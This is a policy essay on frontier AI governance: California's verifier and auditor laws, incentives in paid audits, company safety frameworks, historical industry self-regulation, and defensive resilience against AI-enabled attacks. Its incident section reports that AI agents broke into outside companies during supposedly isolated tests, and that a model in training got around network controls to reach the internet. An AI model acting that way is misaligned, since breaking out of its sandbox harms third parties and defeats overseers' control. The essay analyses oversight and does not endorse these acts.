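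Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register with the agency before selling or carrying out an audit of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or have financial or other ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe any deficiencies, how to fix them, and the limits of the audit.

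These rules apply to auditors, and neither law requires developers to be audited. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was removed to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 in response to the Hugging Face attack and other recent incidents. The order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's summary gives both dates for the registry, but its list of deadlines also gives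 December.

The order also gave the state until 16 November to recommend stronger laws, with help from outside experts. One idea was to place verifiers inside frontier laboratories to carry out regular audits. Another was to have them check the safety plans and risk assessments that developers already file with the state. A third was an emergency shutoff, though CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order itself did not require developers to install one.

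Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, and they would reverse much of what SB 813 had just settled. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Hadfield was one of the four experts on the panel. The recommendations are closer to her original idea than Ball's scheme is, because the government would set the goals and developers could not opt out.

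The panel also wants the state to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. More unusually, it suggests that state officials could assign verifiers to audits instead of letting developers hire their own. None of this is law yet. State legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

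### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut chose a smaller experiment, a multi-year pilot created by a broad AI law it enacted in spring 2026. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Weil reports that their certificates will help companies in court but won't shield them completely. The pilot lets legislators see whether developers join and whether verifiers ever refuse to certify anyone before the state commits to a permanent system. But catastrophes are rare, so a few years are unlikely to show whether certified models cause fewer of them.

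### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

Connecticut, the early version of SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act would all let developers choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that refuses to pass a client risks losing next year's fee. Weil compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop for the agency most likely to approve their securities. A federal inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. But some of those downgrades resulted from honest mistakes about house prices, so the figure doesn't measure how much the fees influenced the ratings.

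A randomised trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, gives much better evidence. Gujarat required certain factories to have an annual pollution audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, while the rest kept the old system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

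At the chosen factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee, well above the usual price, from a central fund. Soon after the auditors' visits, separate technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once told the truth mainly where the factory was not paying them, so incentives explain the false reports better than a lack of skill does.

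Emissions from the factories under the new system also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### How far the result carries over

The trial shows that auditors can be routinely dishonest when their clients choose and pay them, and that the same people become much more honest under different terms. There are signs of similar pressure in AI. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR depends on developers for access to their models, and that dependence can create pressure even without a large fee.

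Pollution auditors in Gujarat were easy to check because a second technician could measure emissions from the same chimney. Most risks from frontier AI have no agreed measurement, so two verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are more like chimney readings because a second team can repeat them.

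The state could check tests like these by rerunning only a sample. If it reran a random fifth of a verifier's tests, it would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of rerunning at least one of three falsified tests, and an 89% chance if ten were falsified. This partly answers Weil's objection that a government without the expertise to check developers cannot check verifiers either. The government would need some experts, but far fewer than an agency that ran every test itself. Officials would still struggle to tell whether a verifier had chosen the right tests.

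The trial also changed several things at once, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of higher fees, repeat measurements and bonuses. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke a legal limit, whereas a developer in California that dislikes the result of a voluntary audit can choose not to have another.

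### Choosing and paying verifiers differently

Random assignment removes a developer's power to reward leniency with repeat business. It works best with many auditors of similar ability, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. A verifier may also need months to understand a developer's systems. A three-year assignment would give it more time to learn than a one-year assignment, but it would also let a friendly relationship develop. Verifiers' staff may also hope for jobs at the companies they audit. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers people who arrive from a client but not people who leave to join one.

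Random assignment also gives up much of the competition that Ball and Hadfield wanted. If a verifier gets the same number of clients whatever it does, it has less reason to invent a better or cheaper test. A bonus for accuracy like Gujarat's could restore some competition, because verifiers could earn more by finding faults that the state's own checks confirm.

Pooling fees prevents developers from withholding a verifier's payment or bargaining it down, but verifiers still have a reason to be lenient if developers choose who audits them. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million into a state fund, which pays verifiers $10 million per audit. A lenient verifier could attract three audits and receive $30 million, while a strict one receives nothing. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to assign the audits. The California panel also proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but the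 revenue would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and would not make auditors more independent.

Weil would have insurers choose the verifiers, as part of the compulsory insurance he proposes, because an insurer that hires a lenient verifier will lose money on claims. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who bought it. Much of the danger from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

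This remedy keeps competition, since insurers can switch whenever they find a more accurate verifier. But an insurer with a $300 million limit loses no more in a $100 billion accident than in a $300 million one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that matter only for catastrophes. Weil accepts this. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

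Letting insurers choose verifiers is also incompatible with a full version of Ball's shield. If nobody can sue a developer over misuse, its insurer has no misuse claims to pay and no financial reason to check whether the verifier tested for misuse. A legislature that wants insurers to keep verifiers honest must leave developers liable. Verifiers could still help insurers in that case, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensing IVOs as one of four steps to make AI risks easier to insure.

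The remedies suit different harms, and a legislature could combine them. Insurers could choose verifiers for fraud, data theft and other losses they can afford to cover. For catastrophic risks, the state could assign verifiers at random, pay them from a fund and repeat some of their tests. Developers would have to pay for both, and they would lose the freedom to choose their own regulator, which was one of the main attractions of the original idea.

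## Companies governing themselves

Frontier developers already follow some safety rules they wrote themselves. The most important are in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release without extra protection. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require the largest developers to publish a framework, but let them decide most of its content.

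### How a safety framework works

A framework specifies a capability threshold, how to test whether a model has crossed it, what safeguards must follow, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

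OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level on 1 September 2026. It had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this triggered stronger safeguards.

Each step depends on the company's own judgment, starting with the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The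 July version clarifies that steady progress does not count, even if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That may be sensible, but Anthropic was defining a threshold that would constrain Anthropic itself.

The company also chooses the tests and decides how hard its testers try to make the model behave dangerously. If they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can score below the threshold.

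Safeguard requirements leave similar room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specifies how confident it must be that a safeguard works. In April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

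Anthropic's final decisions rest with insiders too, though outsiders have some influence. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves training and release decisions. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

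### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

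The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Companies did much worse on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

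These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score badly. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither got full credit. A high score also does not show that the promise changed a company's behavior, since the company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

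In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. When *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories the paper names. Publishing a document is easy and anyone can check whether it exists, so these missing frameworks are a poor sign for promises that are harder to keep.

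*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a release.

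The benchmark came from an earlier paper that three of the same researchers co-wrote, and it compares a very young industry with much older ones. A score of 18% is therefore better read as falling far short of a demanding ideal than as outright failure. The study also scored only the wording of the frameworks. Anthropic scored highest partly because it had committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that commitment two months later.

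### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set required protections for each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it reached the next level before those protections were ready. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

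Economists call this a collective action problem. Suppose a joint pause would cost each of five developers $500 million, and each values the extra safety at $1 billion. All five would gain from pausing together. But a company that stopped alone might lose $2 billion of business to the others and barely make the world safer, so none stops. Anthropic adds that a lone pause could increase the danger, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

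That last argument works only if the company that stops is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all follow the same reasoning, none of them will pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

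Neither circumstance is likely to arise soon. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and no company can see enough of its rivals' safeguards to have strong evidence about all of them. In April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. That goes too far. Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without explanation. But the pledge was supposed to matter when competition made it expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it because of competition.

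### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and Meta later disclosed a testing incident of its own. All of these incidents happened during tests that were supposed to be isolated from other people's systems.

In August OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also tightened its controls and began rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead.

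OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. On 20 September a model in training got around the company's network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the "safety cases" the company has since introduced, which require stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

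In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model and called for legal limits on AI development (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

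Supporters of self-governance can point out that these companies stopped without being ordered to. They gave up weeks in a race where a few months' lead is valuable, and they acted much faster than a legislature could have.

Critics can reply that OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both promote licensed private verifiers, so they have a stake in the argument. Their claim is too strong in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack and could have disclosed it itself. The claim holds up better for Anthropic, which failed to notice its own models' break-ins for months.

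OpenAI's record fits the critics' account better. Its framework did not prevent the July attack, and another model got past its controls about three weeks after the company restarted the postponed run. Nobody outside the company had the authority to check before training resumed, though an inspector might have made the same mistake.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence for self-governance, if it happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original start date or can see when training begins. It also reports that Anthropic had told investors, in the October prospectus for its share sale, about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus could bring lawsuits, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something. In this case, securities law gave outsiders more assurance than the company's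 safety policy could. Anthropic alone still decides when its security is good enough to continue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

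1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This structure is sensible and would fill real gaps, since seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can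 therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat's factories. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that legislation might eventually make sense.

### Three precedents

The usual example of successful self-governance is biologists' pause in work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and laboratories generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. They required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them for the riskier experiments, and ruled out the most dangerous ones.

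The scientists governed themselves for less than two years. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned their plan into federal guidelines, and an institution that broke them could lose its research grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many agreed to follow them. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1978 as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared. The biologists had stopped their experiments before any known harm occurred, but most of them worked in universities and had little money at stake.

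American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant and rates it from 1 to 5. The institute shares the ratings privately with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also charges more to cover plants with poor ratings.

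The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators also share the cost of a very expensive accident.

Even so, the institute needed a regulator's backing. For years it had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives left. Across the industry, annual emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The commission also tightened its own rules over that period, so the improvement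 was not all due to the institute.

The chemical industry's American trade association adopted a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on pollution, accidents and public information. At first nobody from outside checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not penalise or expel companies that ignored them.

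Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size, its industry and how toxic its emissions were. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing what the programme required.

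The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study they found that members had fewer accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion immediately hurts the whole industry's reputation, while a gradual rise in emissions rarely does. The association later required outside certification.

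### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

In these cases, self-governance worked best when a few organisations shared a reputation, outsiders inspected them, defectors faced a penalty and the government could step in.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Small research community | A few dozen companies | More than 100 companies | A handful in the US, others in China |
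| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Partial |
| Outside inspection | Safety committees at each institution | Visiting teams and federal inspectors | None at first | Mostly on terms the developer accepts |
| Penalty for defectors | Loss of grants | Higher premiums, closure by the regulator | None in practice | Bad publicity |
| Threat of law | Bills in Congress, local bans | A regulator with power to close plants | New laws after Bhopal | Real but uncertain |

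Frontier AI comes closest on numbers, since the six companies in the accord include most of the leading American developers. But companies outside the accord matter more than they would in nuclear power. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind, so a long pause by the six could let others catch up.

AI companies only partly share a reputation, because they also compete to look safer than each other. Amodei treats this competition as a strength. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which usually become more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to seem a good fit. This pressure also works only for practices that recruits can see. A nuclear operator,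 by contrast, has a reason to fix a rival's hidden faults. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta may have given AI companies somewhat more reason to do the same.

Outside inspection is weak. Anthropic invites reviewers, and the federal government examines some models before release with their developers' consent. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for these federal reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). California's licensed auditors could help, but only with developers that volunteer.

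A developer that breaks the White House accord loses only some goodwill. Insurers could penalize violations, as they do for nuclear reactors, but the policies available to AI companies are far too small. The companies could also punish each other, for example by agreeing to stop sharing research with any company that breaks the accord, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new AI models would limit what customers can buy, and it might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and struck down their professional society's ban on it. Competitors can also cooperate to delay safety measures. The government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution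 controls, in a case they settled in 1969, and AI companies that coordinate on safety could make a similar agreement.

Companies face much less legal risk if they share test methods and incident reports, or if each decides separately to pause, than if they agree to pause together. Congress could exempt a joint safety pause from antitrust law, but Trump's signature on the accord does not provide that exemption. Any exemption should be narrow and require an official to supervise the agreement, because companies could otherwise use it to hide a cartel.

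The leading developers now want the government to impose rules that they cannot agree on among themselves. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily started with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers prove their safeguards work before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies do not lose business. These proposals might also benefit companies that are already ahead, but the competitive pressure they address is real. The threat of legislation is growing in the states and in the new Congress, though Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029.

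## Protecting likely targets instead of restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to justify licensing, and they want governments to focus on making attacks fail. They call this resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they argue that keeping dangerous models away from criminals relies on a single chokepoint, which could disappear if one breakthrough made training cheaper. Good backups, by contrast, make a hospital safer whichever model an attacker uses.

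Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed something similar in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They point out that controls on models get harder to maintain as more developers appear, and block useful as well as harmful work. They want adaptation to complement those controls, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat resilience as the main defence.

The internet is a precedent for protecting targets instead of restricting a technology. When worms began to spread between computers, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and improved their patching, and governments did not restrict access to the network. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was rough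 and that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

### Where defence can act

A model's answer does no harm until someone acts on it, and each further step gives defenders a chance to intervene.

| | What a model could supply | What the attacker still needs | What can stop the attack | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A software flaw and a program to exploit it | A target that still has the flaw | Patches, two-factor login, separated networks | Backups, ways to work without computers |
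| Biological attack | Instructions and troubleshooting | DNA, equipment, practical skill | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials | Early detection, masks, vaccines |
| Fraud | Convincing messages, a cloned voice | A payment and an account to receive it | Checks on unusual payments | Freezing and returning the money |

If an attack has to get past four independent defences that each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in 16 succeeds. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.8% chance of at least one success (1 − (15/16)^100). Layers of defence therefore help most when each attempt is expensive, as in biology, and least when a program can try thousands of targets overnight.

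Fraud controls can use AI too. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

DNA screening works at an earlier stage. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. Most large suppliers do this voluntarily, but in a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update,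 the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why defenders have limited time to prepare. She observes that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can monitor the frontier by tracking a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep everyone from obtaining a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a gaming computer.

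Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, officials know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or forecasting its arrival. For example, developers have begun testing how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

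Protecting targets is thus only partly an alternative to restricting models, because the buffer exists only while developers keep their best models private. Toner supports limited delays for this reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricted access might help in the short run but object to making it permanent.

### How long the buffer lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so releasing one ends the buffer for its capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

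That estimate covers general ability. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the attack.

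Other measurements suggest a longer buffer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the October gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests the true gap in general ability may be almost twice what public benchmarks show.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which AISI considers one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one would reach similar ability between August and November. AISI warns that its figures cannot predict whether open developers will match that jump on the usual schedule. In a later joint British and American test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders may therefore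 have some time left before open models reach Mythos-level hacking, but they would be unwise to count on much.

### How long defenders need

Maintainers can write most patches well within that time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Installing patches takes longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

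On those figures, half of the affected systems would be safe 69 days after a maintainer started work, well within a four-month buffer. The slowest organisations would take longer than four months, and they include some of the most important targets. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. Some equipment cannot be made safe at all. SonicWall recently urged customers to replace an old line of firewalls immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

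A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Google has found at least one real operation in which AI turns new patches into attacks with no human involved. Once a patch is public, users may have only days to install it, however long the buffer was.

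Expanding DNA screening takes much longer than patching software. President Biden ordered federal rules in October 2023, and officials published them the following April. The rules gave researchers with federal funding a year to start buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but did not cover buyers without federal funding. Days after the rules were due to take effect in 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. Twenty-one months after Biden's order, the United States still had no settled rule.

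### Giving defenders the strongest models first

AI companies have tried to use the buffer by giving selected defenders early access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026. It added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models for defensive work, while members of Daybreak Red get models that are trained to find and exploit flaws and that refuse fewer requests. Even an open developer can do this briefly, as Z.ai did when it gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the public release for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

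The best published results come from companies with large security teams. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively," but that may be premature. In November OpenAI announced that its new GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 more flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Mozilla patched those too, but each stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

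Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws, and its public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The count came from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

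The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because nobody had checked most of the 37,966 and the ledger may omit some fixes. In September Anthropic reported 421 fixes on its dashboard, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 in the ledger. But by November maintainers had received more than 4,800 reports that still had no confirmed fix. Many were also less urgent than they looked. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

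Early access has therefore moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 in an average month last year, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). IT staff then have to test and install the patches. Attackers seem to use very few flaws. Of the roughly 95,000 catalogued this year, about 200 are on the federal list of those known to be exploited. Overworked staff can start with that list, but a flaw is added only after attackers have used it.

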